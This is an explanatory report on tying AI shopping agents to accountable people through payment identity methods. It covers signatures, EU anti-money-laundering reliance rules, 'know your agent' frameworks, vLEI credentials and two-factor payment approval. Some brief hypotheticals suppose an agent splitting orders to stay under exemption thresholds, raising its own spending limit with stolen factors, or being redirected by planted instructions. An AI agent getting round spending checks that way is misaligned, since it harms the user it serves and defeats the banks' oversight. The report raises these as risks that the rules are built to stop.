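# Tying AI agents to accountable people and organisations with the identity methods of online payments

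## What it means to tie an AI agent to an accountable person

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, such as finding a product and buying it. Tying an agent to an accountable person means giving anyone who deals with it a reliable way to reach the person or organisation that will answer for what it does. Online payment systems already do something similar for people. A bank checks a customer's identity once, the customer approves purchases from a phone the bank recognises, and the shop gets paid even though it knows almost nothing about the customer. Payment companies now want to extend these methods to AI agents. In September 2026 Ant International, the payments arm of the Chinese company Ant Group, said it had begun work with Mastercard and Visa on a shared "know your agent" framework, as Gordon reported in *‘Know your agent’* (2026).

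Suppose a bank customer, Ines, lets a shopping agent spend up to 200 euros a month for her, with a limit of 80 euros per purchase. An outside company runs the agent. An online shop receives an order for an 80-euro coffee grinder with Ines's address on it. The shop wants to know who sent the order, what the sender had permission to do, and who pays if something goes wrong. The agent might have picked the wrong grinder, Ines might say she never wanted one, or the sender might have nothing to do with Ines.

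Shops already receive orders like this. In July 2026, Visa announced live purchases by agents in Europe, with more than 30 card-issuing banks and merchants taking part (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). Dutch IT Channel's *Visa zet AI-agents in voor live transacties in Europa* described those agents as choosing products within limits the cardholder had set, much as Ines's agent does. In September, Meta introduced Muse, an agent that shops and checks out for its user. By the last week of November, Muse was placing 53% of the agent orders that the fraud-prevention company Forter saw across its network of merchants.

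Shopping by AI agents is growing very fast but is still small. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) put agent orders between 26 and 30 November at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, with an average order of $218. According to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), which cites the New York Times, the payment processor Stripe recorded only $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds it recorded over the same days a year earlier. The two companies' figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different shops and a 197-fold increase is easy to reach from a tiny base.

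Forter's figures on how agents place orders also matter for Ines's shop. In the week of 23 November, agents placed 80% of their orders through the shop's ordinary web pages, filling in the forms as a person would. That share was 15% in early September.

### Four jobs that look like one

"Knowing who sent the order" covers four different things. Identification picks one individual out of many, so that the order is tied to Ines and not another customer with her surname. Authentication checks that the identification is right, for example by asking for a password or a signature. Authorisation settles what the party may do, here spend up to 80 euros a purchase and 200 a month. Accountability means that some person or organisation has to explain what happened, repay the loss or take the penalty, and that others can find them and make them do it. Unlike the other three, accountability is not something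 a computer can test for at the checkout.

Each of these can hold without the others. An 80-euro gift card authorises spending without identifying the spender. An agent that orders a 120-euro grinder for Ines may name her correctly and pass every authentication check but still lack the authority to buy it. A bank that refunds a customer after a card theft bears the cost of an order it did not place.

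A correct username and password identify an account, but they don't prove that the customer is the one using it. In October 2026, large US banks reported finding unvetted agents at work inside customers' accounts. In many cases the customers had given the agent their username or password, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Collins reported in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026) that major US banks have told customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked.

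*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates authentication from authorisation in much the same way as above, but its third concept is auditability, which means that all parties can inspect the claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them. Auditability helps with accountability because disputes are hard to settle without records, but even a perfect record of a bad purchase does not by itself get the buyer a refund.

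### What the name attaches to

A shop that understands all four jobs still has to work out what it is identifying. "Ines's agent" refers loosely to a stack of software and companies, and a name can attach to any layer of it.

| Layer | In Ines's case | What a name here is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI model underneath | Very little, since thousands of unrelated agents may use the same one |
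| Developer | The company that trained the model | Finding a firm with assets, though one that has probably never heard of Ines |
| Agent software | The shopping product: a model plus instructions and tools | Recognising the product and deciding whether to serve it |
| Instance | The one running copy that placed this order, with its own memory and access to keys | Tracing an order to a particular process, if somebody kept the logs |
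| Operator | The outside company that runs the agent | Complaining, blocking, perhaps suing |
| Principal | Ines, for whom the agent acts | Charging, delivering and refunding |

The same party can appear in more than one row. If Ines ran the agent on her own laptop, she would be both operator and principal. A principal can also be a company, such as one whose AI agent reorders printer paper.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides the software side into similar layers and explains why each gives only part of an identity. Two deployments of the same model share one identity at the model level even when they behave quite differently. People can change the agent software's configuration, and an attacker can redirect the agent by planting instructions in the text it reads, without touching the model. A credential for a running instance proves that a trusted process is communicating,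 but not what that process will do next. The last category, delegated identity, consists of what somebody has authorised the agent to do, and is the only one that can be traced to a party with legal standing.

The chain has to end with a person or organisation because an agent has no legal personhood. As Birch puts it, agents have no money, rights or liabilities, at least for now. A shop can't collect 80 euros from a model or a running process. A name for either is useful to the extent that it leads to Ines, the operator or the developer. In practice, many such names can't be traced far. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords that several programs use at once.

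### Keys and signatures

Nearly every method for linking these layers uses digital signatures. A signer starts with a key pair, two very large numbers that a computer generates together. The private key stays secret and the public key can go to anyone. To sign a message, software combines it with the private key and produces a short string, the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can then run a check:

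signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = true or false

The check passes only if the matching private key produced the signature for that exact message. If Ines signs "up to 80 euros" and somebody changes it to "up to 800 euros", the check fails. Working out the private key from the public key would take far more computing power than anyone has, provided the keys are long enough and the method is sound.

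So a valid signature shows that something with control of the private key signed this message, and that the message has not changed since. It does not show who had control, which could have been Ines, her son using her unlocked phone, a thief, or a program running on her device without her knowledge. It also does not show why the person signed. Someone who misread the screen or was talked into signing by a fraudster produces the same signature as someone who understood every word. The checker also cannot be sure when the message was signed unless it contains something fresh, such as a random number the checker has just sent.

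The signature also does not prove that the public key belongs to Ines. Somebody has to vouch for that separately, usually a bank or another firm that has met her, in person or otherwise, and keeps a record that the key is hers. If that record is wrong or empty, good cryptography does not fix it. Birch calls the credential "a well-signed statement about nobody" when an agent's authority starts with a shell company.

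### One 80-euro payment, from account to settlement

The payment system links keys, names and money in a fixed order. Suppose first that Ines buys the grinder herself by card, without an agent.

1. She opens a bank account. The bank checks who she is, as anti-money-laundering law requires (the law's term is customer due diligence), and puts her name against an account number.
2. The bank issues her a card, so that a card number now leads to the account.
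3. She installs the bank's app. In a typical design the app creates a key pair on her phone, and the bank records the public key as hers.
4. The shop has meanwhile gone through a check of its own with its acquirer, the payment firm that collects card money on its behalf.
5. Ines puts the grinder in her basket and types in the card number. The shop's payment provider passes the details through the card network to her bank and asks it to confirm that the cardholder is really there.
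6. The app shows her the amount and the name of the shop. She approves with a fingerprint and the phone signs, which gives the bank two independent factors, the phone and the finger.
7. The acquirer sends the payment request to her bank along with the evidence that she approved. The bank looks at her balance, agrees, and reserves 80 euros.
8. Settlement follows, usually within a few days. The bank pays the acquirer through the card network, the acquirer pays the shop after taking fees, and the 80 euros leave Ines's account.

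Card networks call the bank's agreement in the seventh step "authorisation". This is narrower than authorisation in the sense above, because the bank agrees only to one payment, without anyone deciding what Ines may do in general.

The shop knows fairly little about its customer. It has a delivery address, a card number or a stand-in for one, and approval from a bank that has checked her. Identity specialists call the shop a relying party because it acts on a credential or check that another party made. An AI agent would take over the shopping and the form-filling in the fifth step, and if Ines is asleep, it would have to get through the sixth step without her.

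### What the shop should be able to verify

South and colleagues offer a short specification for the missing piece. They call it authenticated delegation: instructing an AI system to do a task in such a way that third parties can verify

- that the entity they are dealing with is an AI agent;
- that the agent is acting on behalf of a specific human user;
- that the agent has the permissions it needs for the specific actions.

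For the grinder, the shop should be able to verify that software sent the order, that it did so for Ines, and that an 80-euro purchase falls within what she allowed. Ines could type her card number into the agent's instructions and add "never spend more than 80 euros", but the limit would hold only as long as the agent followed it, and the shop couldn't see it. For an agent buying a flight, South and colleagues recommend storing the card securely with a booking service and setting explicit spending limits there, so that the budget doesn't depend on the model following instructions. In their technical proposal, the user signs a statement of the agent's authority, a forerunner of the mandates that payment firms now use.

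People in the payments business have arrived at nearly the same list. Birch tells merchants to ask which agent this is, whom it is acting for, and whether that person told it to do this. Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, asked in a talk that Gordon covered who the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it. Their last questions differ, because a person can give an agent permission to spend money without telling it to make a particular purchase. If Ines's agent had permission to spend 80 euros and bought a grinder, she could truthfully say that the order was within her limits and that she never asked for it. The specification from South and colleagues covers permission. Whether the person gave the instruction is harder to establish, but a shop facing a dispute would probably want to know.

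None of these lists covers who pays. The three properties also leave out the operator, which may well hold the agent's keys and can quickly change its software. A shop could verify all three and still not know whether to complain to Ines or to the company that runs her agent.

Researchers also disagree about whether existing identity systems can tie agents to accountable people. South and colleagues think delegating to an agent needn't differ much in kind from letting a calendar application read one's appointments, though it calls for more care, and they build on the login standards that websites already use. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can create an identity system for agents by extending the one for humans, since an agent has no body to measure, often keeps no memory between sessions, and can respond differently to the same input. The disagreement is partly about what the identity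 is for. Otsuka and colleagues want it to give some information about how the agent will behave, while a shop that needs to know whom to charge for a coffee grinder can manage with less. But two of the difficulties they raise apply even to the shop.

The first is copying. Anyone with access to an agent's files can run a second instance, and if those files include the key, both instances produce equally valid signatures. The second is transfer. If Ines or the operator lends or sells a password, key or token, or a thief steals it, the new holder can pass the same checks.

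## Checking who the customer is, and relying on another firm's check

If somebody copies Ines's agent or steals its key, an investigator can trace the money to a bank account and find whatever name the bank has on file. Anti-money-laundering law sets out how the bank must check that name. It also allows other regulated firms to reuse part of the check, which seems useful for a shop or an agent company.

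The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. Until then, the main instrument is Directive (EU) 2015/849, which each member state has written into national law somewhat differently.

### What the bank checks

Customer due diligence takes more than a look at a passport. Under the new regulation, it goes roughly like this:

1. The bank identifies Ines. It collects her names, her place and date of birth, her nationality and her usual address, along with a national identification number if she has one.
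2. It verifies those details. It can use a passport or identity card, backed up where relevant by other reliable and independent sources. Or it can accept an electronic identity that reaches the "substantial" or "high" level of assurance under EU law.
3. If the customer is a company, the bank finds the people who own or control it, known as its beneficial owners.
4. It makes sure it understands what the account is for. Where necessary it asks how much money the customer expects to move, where the money comes from and where it will go.
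5. It monitors the account for as long as the customer has it, comparing the payments with what it knows about her.

Finding a company's owners can take some arithmetic. Anyone with 25% or more of the shares or voting rights counts as a beneficial owner. For indirect holdings, the bank multiplies the shares along each chain of companies and adds up the results. Suppose Marek owns 10% of the company that runs Ines's agent, and also owns 40% of a holding company that has another 40% of it:

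0.10 + (0.40 × 0.40) = 0.26

Marek has 26%, so the bank must identify him. It may also have to identify people with few or no shares, for instance if they have the right to appoint most of the board. If the bank has tried everything and still finds nobody, it records that and identifies the company's senior managers instead, so its file can be complete without showing who owns or controls the company.

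Monitoring includes keeping the customer's file up to date. The bank has to refresh it at least every five years for most customers and every year for high-risk ones, and sooner if it learns that something has changed. The detailed guidelines on monitoring are still in draft. The regulation required AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, to issue them by 10 July, but its consultation on them ran from June to 3 September (AMLA, 2026).

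The bank must also check whether Ines is on a sanctions list or holds a prominent public office. If it can't complete its due diligence, it has to turn her away or end the relationship, and consider reporting her to the authorities. It normally verifies her identity before the relationship starts, but for low-risk customers it may wait up to 60 days.

Some of the bank's duties matter more once software starts using the account. The European Union requires the bank to identify any person who claims to act for a customer and to verify that person's authority to do so. The bank must also apply due diligence whenever it doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer or someone she has authorised. Unvetted agents like those US banks found in customers' accounts might well raise that doubt in Europe.

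It is less clear whether "any person" covers Ines's agent, and the wording seems to allow two readings. Software isn't a person in law, and one could treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser, so that only Ines is acting. But an outside company runs the agent, and that company is a legal person that arguably acts for her when its software picks a grinder and pays for it. On that reading, her bank would have to identify the company and check its authority, which would do much to tie the agent to somebody accountable.

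### Using another firm's check

The regulation applies to banks, other financial institutions and a list of trades that includes notaries, estate agents, casinos and gold dealers. EU law calls them obliged entities. Article 48 lets one obliged entity rely on another for three of the nine duties in Article 20(1):

- (a) finding out who the customer is and checking it against evidence;
- (b) doing the same, within reason, for a company's beneficial owners;
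- (c) understanding the purpose of the business relationship.

The relying firm must carry out the other six duties itself. It must check sanctions lists (d), find out about the customer's job or business (e), monitor transactions (f) and look for people with prominent public functions (g). It must also identify anyone else for whose benefit the customer is acting (h), and verify the authority and identity of anyone acting for the customer (i). Duty (i) might cover an agent's operator, and the firm could not meet it by relying on the bank's check.

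The firm relied upon must apply the same due diligence and record-keeping rules, or equivalent ones if it is outside the EU, and an authority must supervise it to a similar standard. The rules generally exclude firms in countries that the EU has identified as posing particular money-laundering risks, unless they are branches or subsidiaries of EU firms and follow their group's rules.

Under Article 49, the relying firm must obtain the necessary information about the three duties. It must also make sure it can get, on request, copies of the identification details, the supporting documents and whatever the other firm collected about the purpose of the relationship. The other firm must provide them within five working days. The two firms set out the terms in a written agreement, unless they belong to the same group and have an internal procedure for it.

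Reliance saves the second firm work, but under European Union rules that firm remains ultimately responsible for due diligence, even if the bank it relied on accepted a forged passport. The bank keeps its own duties, including the duty to report suspicious transactions. Article 50 requires AMLA to issue guidelines on when reliance is acceptable and who does what. They are due by 10 July 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply, so firms may have very little time to read them beforehand.

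Other countries have similar arrangements, partly because they follow the anti-money-laundering standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. Under *Recommendation 17*, as published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, the firm relied upon should itself be subject to due diligence and record-keeping requirements. The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 also allow a firm to rely on another regulated firm, but keep the relying firm liable for any failure.

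US rules are more lenient towards the relying bank. A US bank can rely on another federally regulated institution's customer identification if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances and the other institution certifies every year that it has an anti-money-laundering programme. When US agencies adopted the rule in 2003, they said that a bank meeting those conditions would not be held responsible if the other institution failed to identify a customer properly.

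### Outsourcing, bank logins and signed attributes

People use "relying on the bank's check" for several arrangements that have little to do with Article 48.

With outsourcing, a bank hires a contractor, perhaps a company that compares selfies with passport photos. The contractor follows the bank's procedures and legally counts as part of the bank, which stays fully liable for the contractor's work. The contractor doesn't have to be an obliged entity. The bank must notify its supervisor beforehand, and it can't let the contractor decide whether to accept a customer or what risk profile to assign. With reliance, the other firm has checked Ines as its own customer, under its own procedures. CFATF's text draws much the same distinction in excluding outsourcing from the recommendation on reliance.

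When Ines logs in to a website with her bank identity, the website sends her to her bank's login page, and the bank confirms that she logged in. The website learns that somebody can pass the bank's login at that moment, and perhaps gets a name. It gets no right to see the copy of her passport, and the bank takes on no duty to explain how it checked her identity.

A digital wallet, in this sense, is an app that holds signed statements about its user. One might state that Ines is over 18, or that a certain bank account is hers. A shop can check the signature, but the statement describes what the issuer believed when it signed, and nothing in Articles 48 to 50 obliges the issuer to produce the evidence behind it. (Wallets can also approve payments, which is a separate function.)

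A regulated firm can still use an electronic identity as evidence in its own due diligence, provided the identity reaches the required level of assurance. Because the firm is then verifying the customer itself, it needs no reliance agreement with the bank, but it must also work out what the account is for.

### A second firm relies on Ines's bank

Suppose Ines opens an account with a second payment firm, which will hold the 200 euros a month that her agent may spend. The firm is an obliged entity and has a reliance agreement with her bank. It can learn quite a lot:

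- her name, date and place of birth, nationality and address, as the bank recorded them;
- which documents or electronic identity the bank used to verify them, with copies on request;
- what she told the bank about the purpose of her account there.

It does not learn:

- whether Ines controls the bank account today, or still has the phone that the bank recognises;
- whether her details are current, since the bank may have last refreshed them almost five years ago;
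- whether the bank has noticed anything odd about her payments;
- whether she has authorised an agent, and which company runs it.

The biggest gap is that the file doesn't show who is in control now, only that a real person called Ines once satisfied the bank. If she had rented her account to a stranger last month, the bank could hand over the same file, with the same genuine passport. To check that Ines is opening the new account herself, the second firm needs something fresh from her, such as a login or a signature from a key that the bank has registered as hers.

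The information about purpose may not help much either. Ines probably told her bank that she wanted an account for her salary and household bills, while the new account is for software to shop with. The European Union lets a firm rely on another firm's check for this duty, but also expects it to understand the purpose of its own relationship with the customer. A sensible firm would ask Ines about the agent and who operates it.

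### Can the shop or the agent's operator rely on the bank?

Under Article 48, both the firm that checks the customer and the firm that relies on the check must be obliged entities. The shop selling the coffee grinder isn't an obliged entity, and neither is an ordinary software company that runs shopping agents.

| Who wants to use the bank's check | Covered by the regulation? | Can it rely on the bank's check of Ines? |
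|---|---|---|
| A payment firm that holds Ines's money | Yes | Yes, for three of the nine duties |
| A payment firm that only starts payments from her bank account | Yes | No need, because for this service its customer is the shop |
| A shop selling coffee grinders | No | No |
| A jeweller dealing regularly in gold | Yes | In principle, when it has to carry out due diligence on her |
| A software company running her agent | No | No |

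This regulation does not require the operator to carry out due diligence on Ines, so the operator has no such duty to meet by relying on the bank. It could still sign a contract in which the bank promises to confirm her identity, which might be useful but would be an ordinary commercial promise. No anti-money-laundering supervisor would make the operator keep proper records or ask why it had accepted a doubtful customer.

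If the operator checks Ines's passport when she signs up, her bank can't rely on that check either. The operator doesn't apply the due diligence rules and nobody supervises it under them, so it fails both of Article 48's conditions. It could supply the written agreement and the copies within five working days, but that wouldn't be enough because these are required in addition to the two conditions. The bank could instead hire the operator as a contractor, but the bank would then have to impose its own procedures and answer for all of the operator's work.

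Whether a payment licence would solve the operator's problem depends on the service it covers. A payment initiation service, which starts a transfer from an account that the payer holds with another firm, would suit a shopping agent. But for that service, European Union due diligence rules treat the merchant as the customer. The operator would have to check the coffee shop, and would have no duty to check Ines for which it could use her bank's file. If the operator held Ines's money, it would have that duty, because she would be its customer.

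A jeweller that regularly deals in precious metals is an obliged entity. But without a continuing relationship or grounds for suspicion, it normally has to carry out due diligence only on transactions of at least 10,000 euros, so the sale of an 80-euro pair of earrings wouldn't require it.

So the law on reliance gives neither the shop nor the operator a way to use the bank's file on Ines. In an ordinary card payment the shop doesn't need the file, since her bank approves the payment. The operator presumably has its own bank account, with a bank that has checked the operator's owners, but the shop has no right to use that bank's file either.

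### What the "know your agent" frameworks check

Payment networks can write their own rules for agents without waiting for anti-money-laundering law to change. In their joint announcement, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) say they want to link every agent to "a validated operator, cardholder, or business / organization", assess it against shared security and behavioural requirements, and monitor its transactions continuously. The Monetary Authority of Singapore convenes the platform on which they will work together, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026).

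For a shop that wants somebody to answer for an order, the link to an operator is the most useful part. But the companies wrote "or", so the shop might get only a link to the cardholder, Ines, without learning which company runs her agent, or only a link to that company, without learning whose money the agent is spending. The announcement also doesn't define "validated", which could mean a check of the operator's owners down to the 25% shareholders, or little more than a company registration number.

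Ant's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, told CNBC that once an agent registers with Ant, "they don't need to register again with Visa, Mastercard", as quoted in The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. Taken literally, that is close to reliance, with Visa accepting Ant's check in place of its own. This is hard to reconcile with the joint announcement, in which the companies promise that each network will keep its own verification and decision-making. The companies are still exploring common principles, so they may not have decided whether to rely on each other's checks. They also don't explain who bears the loss if one network registers a fraudulent operator and the others accept it, whereas EU law on reliance does answer that question.

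Ant's own framework, launched in April 2026, focuses more on the software. Ant International gives each agent a digital identity, certifies what it may do, and uses an "Agent Trust Rating" to decide how much autonomy it gets. A wallet company could use such a rating to cut off an agent that starts behaving strangely, even if its operator's paperwork is in order. But the rating doesn't identify anyone who could refund Ines.

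*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two business pilots that check somewhat different things. In the first, Visa works with BILL and Billtrust, two companies whose software handles business payments. An agent starts the payment of an invoice that the buyer has approved. Billtrust uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment. Daly doesn't mention a separate check on whoever operates the agent.

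In the other pilot, the South Korean card company Hyundai Card worked with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. Hyundai Card's agent managed the euro balance in its Frankfurt account and could request currency trades. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's own agent could then carry out the trade, pass it to a human or refuse it.

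The Hyundai Card pilot is one of the easiest cases because the company's agent acted on the company's own account, at a bank that already had the company as a customer. If a trade went wrong, the bank would already know who the principal was. Ines's purchase is harder because it involves a consumer, an outside operator and a shop that may never have dealt with either of them. The pilot shows that a bank can check an agent's request against a signed mandate, but it provides little evidence about how to find an operator that nobody in the transaction knows.

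### Linking a company, an officer and an agent

When an agent acts for a company, its bank needs to know which company that is and whether the person who sent the agent had the authority to do so. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the legal entity identifier (LEI), has a proposal for this. An LEI is a code that identifies one organisation worldwide. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), says more than 3.4 million organisations have one.

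An LEI is public, so quoting one proves nothing about the sender. Anybody could put Hyundai Card's code on an order. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, adds signed digital credentials. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) uses the example of a company whose chief financial officer wants an agent to move money between currencies:

1. The company has an LEI and a signed credential showing that it is the organisation the code refers to.
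2. The chief financial officer has a credential that names her and her role, linked to the company's credential.
3. She issues an "Agent Mandate Credential" to the agent. It states which kinds of transaction the agent may make, up to what amount, with whom and until when.
4. The agent sends a payment instruction together with the whole chain of credentials.
5. The payment firm verifies the chain, makes sure that nobody has revoked the mandate, and checks that this payment falls within it.

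The company and officer credentials already exist, while the agent credential is still a proposal. The agent would have its own identifier, and the officer's signed key history would record it as her delegate. The payment firm would keep the account credentials needed to move the money, so the agent would never have to hold a bank password.

This adds to what a key alone can prove. Kech points out that a hardware key can prove that an agent is running on a particular device, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam or that the person who authorised it had the right role. Kech's foundation has an obvious interest in wider use of its credentials, but the argument seems right. Banks must already verify the authority of anyone acting for a customer, and a signed chain could make that check much faster.

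It would not replace the rest of due diligence. The European Union's list of what a bank collects about a company includes the LEI, but only "where available". The bank still has to find the people who own or control the company, ask about its money and check sanctions lists. A shell company with a valid LEI and a properly appointed director could issue valid credentials to its agent. The officer's credential may also not be enough to show that a payment is authorised, because many companies require one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it. GLEIF accepts that the system would need to support several signatures.

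The proposal helps Ines only indirectly. She isn't a legal entity and has no LEI, but the company that runs her agent could have one, and could sign the agent's orders with a credential that leads back to it. The shop would then know which company to complain to, but it would still depend on the bank for everything about Ines.

GLEIF acknowledges that nobody has settled the format of the agent credential or agreed on a standard way for payment firms to receive and check it. If an agent hands part of its work to other agents, it isn't clear whether it may pass on its authority or whether each of them needs a credential from a human. GLEIF also wants a minimal record of who verified what, made at the time of the transaction, so that the parties can resolve the dispute if a check turns out to be wrong. A bank that relies on another firm's due diligence can ask for copies and wait up to five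 working days for them, but an agent may finish a payment in seconds, so the money could be gone before the copies arrive.

GLEIF's working paper also leaves open how to show that the agent sending the instruction is configured as the officer authorised. If someone changes the agent's instructions after she has signed, her credential can remain valid and the payment firm's checks on the chain can still pass.

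## Approving a payment with two factors

The bank's file shows that Ines once passed an identity check. Before 80 euros leave her account, the bank also needs evidence that she is there now and agrees to the payment. EU payment firms normally get this evidence through strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves her identity with at least two independent factors. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), and the UK has its own version. The rules apply when customers access their accounts online, start electronic payments, or do anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud.

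The factors come from three categories:

- knowledge, something only the user knows, such as a PIN;
- possession, something only the user has, such as a phone with a key that the bank has registered as hers;
- inherence, something the user is, such as a fingerprint or a face.

When Ines approves the payment for the coffee grinder with a fingerprint on her phone, she uses two factors, possession (the phone) and inherence (the fingerprint). A PIN and a password would count as only one factor, because both are knowledge.

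### A code that works for one payment

Under Article 4, the factors must produce an authentication code, which the bank accepts only once. Someone who sees the code must not be able to work out Ines's PIN or key from it, or use it to make another code. The code can be a one-time password she types in or a digital signature her phone sends in the background, because the European Commission deliberately left the technology open.

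For remote payments, Article 5 adds dynamic linking. The bank must make Ines aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be valid only for that amount and that payee. One way to do this is with a keyed function:

code = F(key, amount, payee, fresh number)

The key is a secret stored in Ines's phone, which uses it only after she gives her fingerprint. The fresh number is one the bank has not used before. Nobody can predict the output of F without the key. In the simplest design, the bank holds a copy of the key and recalculates the code to check it. If the code is a digital signature, the bank checks it with the public key instead.

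Suppose Ines approves 80 euros to a shop called Coffee Corner, and a thief changes the payee to QuickCash on the way to the bank. With made-up codes, it might look like this:

Ines's phone: F(key, 80.00 EUR, Coffee Corner, 5829) = 417302

The bank: F(key, 80.00 EUR, QuickCash, 5829) = 960518

The thief can only forward the code 417302, which Ines's phone produced for Coffee Corner. The bank calculates the code for the payment it was asked to make, gets 960518, and refuses the payment. A thief without the key could guess, but each six-digit guess has a one in a million chance of being right. The bank must also block further attempts after at most five failures in a row. The fresh number stops Coffee Corner from using the same code for a second 80-euro charge.

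Dynamic linking protects the payment only against changes made after Ines approves it. If her agent has chosen a fraudulent shop, her phone displays that shop's name, and the code is valid if she approves. Dynamic linking also doesn't cover the goods, so the agent could order the wrong grinder at the same price without the bank noticing.

When the final price is not yet known, as with groceries that the shop has to weigh, the European Commission requires approval for the maximum amount the payer has consented to. That would suit an agent with an 80-euro limit, but Ines must still know which shop she is paying.

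### Why the factors must be independent

Article 9 requires payment firms to make sure that a breach of one factor doesn't compromise the others. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of getting Ines's PIN in a given year, and a 1% chance of getting control of the key in her phone:

P(both) = P(PIN) × P(key, if the thief has the PIN)

If the two events are independent, the probability of both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. Suppose instead that Ines types the PIN into the same phone, and that in 95% of cases, malware that can read the PIN can also use the key. The probability is then 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, or almost 1%, so the second factor adds almost no protection.

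Many people shop, bank and approve payments on one phone, so the two factors are often only partly independent. The rules permit this but require safeguards, such as separate secure environments inside the device and ways to detect tampering.

### When the bank can skip the approval

The rules contain exemptions because approving every small purchase would be inconvenient. Agent companies have an interest in these exemptions because an agent can make an exempt payment while its user is asleep. The table lists the main exemptions for online shopping, along with payments that the merchant starts, which fall outside the requirement.

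| Case | Main conditions | Does the 80-euro grinder fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Low value (Article 16) | At most 30 euros, and no more than 100 euros in total or five payments in a row since the last strong authentication | No |
| Trusted payee (Article 13) | Ines has put the shop on a list at her bank, and used two factors to do so | Only if she listed this shop |
| Recurring payment (Article 14) | Same amount and same payee each time, with two factors for the first payment | No, though a coffee subscription might |
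| Low risk (Article 18) | At most 100, 250 or 500 euros, depending on the payment firm's fraud rate, and nothing unusual about the payment | Possibly |
| Started by the merchant | Ines has given the merchant a mandate to collect money | Only if she has given one to this shop |

For low-value payments, the bank chooses whether to count the total amount spent or the number of payments. An agent could split an 80-euro order into three smaller ones to keep each below 30 euros, but either count would stop this fairly soon.

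The low-risk exemption fits the grinder best. For online card payments of up to 100 euros, the payment firm's fraud rate must be no higher than 0.13%. The limit falls to 0.06% for payments of up to 250 euros and 0.01% for up to 500. The firm must also analyse each payment in real time and find nothing abnormal about the spending, behaviour or location. An order from a data centre at 3 a.m. doesn't look much like Ines shopping on her phone. A bank could learn to treat such orders as normal for her, but then an order from anybody else's agent in the same data centre would look normal too.

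The payment firm may use one of these exemptions or still insist on two factors, so neither Ines nor her agent has a right to skip the check. If the firm lets the payment through under an exemption, it has no fresh evidence that Ines wanted to pay.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

These rules are based on a 2015 EU directive, usually called PSD2. The EU is about to replace it with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to the Council voting results cited in Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), and the plenary vote is due on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so the current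 rules will probably remain until the autumn of 2028.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 17 April, contains the negotiators' final compromise. Article 85, which is Article 91 in the version the Council has since adopted, keeps the two-factor requirement and dynamic linking. It also lets a bank use two inherence factors, perhaps a face and a fingerprint, if it can show its supervisor that they are fully independent.

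Other changes concern agents more directly. A bank must use strong authentication when someone remotely orders a "tokenised payment instrument", such as a stand-in card number. If Ines's agent gets its own card number, she will have to approve the number's creation with two factors. Her approval doesn't cover what the agent later buys with it.

Customers will also be able to set a maximum amount per payment or per period for each payment method, and the bank may not change these limits on its own. If the agent has its own card, Ines could set limits of 80 and 200 euros at the bank, where the agent can't ignore them. Raising a limit remotely will require two factors and, by default, a four-hour wait, as The Portugal Brief describes. She can shorten or switch off the wait, but only after a delay. So even an agent that had obtained both her factors couldn't raise its limit and spend the money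 within minutes.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) must draft new exemptions within a year of the regulation entering into force. It may consider the fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. The new exemptions could change the thresholds in the table.

### Can the agent's purchase count as the merchant's?

Some firms might hope to describe agent purchases as merchant-initiated transactions, such as a gym collecting its monthly fee. The Council of the European Union exempts payments started by the payee only if they happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

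Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that agent purchases usually fail this test. If Ines tells her agent to buy a grinder, she has initiated the payment herself. The payer must also give the mandate to the payee, under an agreement between them, but Ines gave hers to the agent, and the shop may never have heard of her before the order arrives.

The wording seems to support this reading. A harder case would be a standing instruction to buy coffee beans whenever the price falls below 12 euros, since Ines does nothing on the day. Even then, her own agent starts the payment, not the shop. According to Berryman, a standing mandate to the merchant itself would still work, but Ines would have to approve it with two factors if she set it up remotely with her bank involved. This could cover beans from a shop she uses every month, but an agent that compares twenty shops would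 need twenty mandates.

Shops use a protocol called 3-D Secure to ask card issuers to authenticate a cardholder. The protocol has a code for "Other payment" that a sender could use for an agent's purchase, but Berryman points out that the code only records what the sender calls the payment.

The new regulation creates a similar route for recurring bank transfers, but that route also depends on an agreement between payer and payee about amounts and frequency. Mail and telephone orders still do not require strong authentication, as long as the payer's bank does other security checks. An agent that phones a shop and reads out a card number might qualify, although this was presumably not intended.

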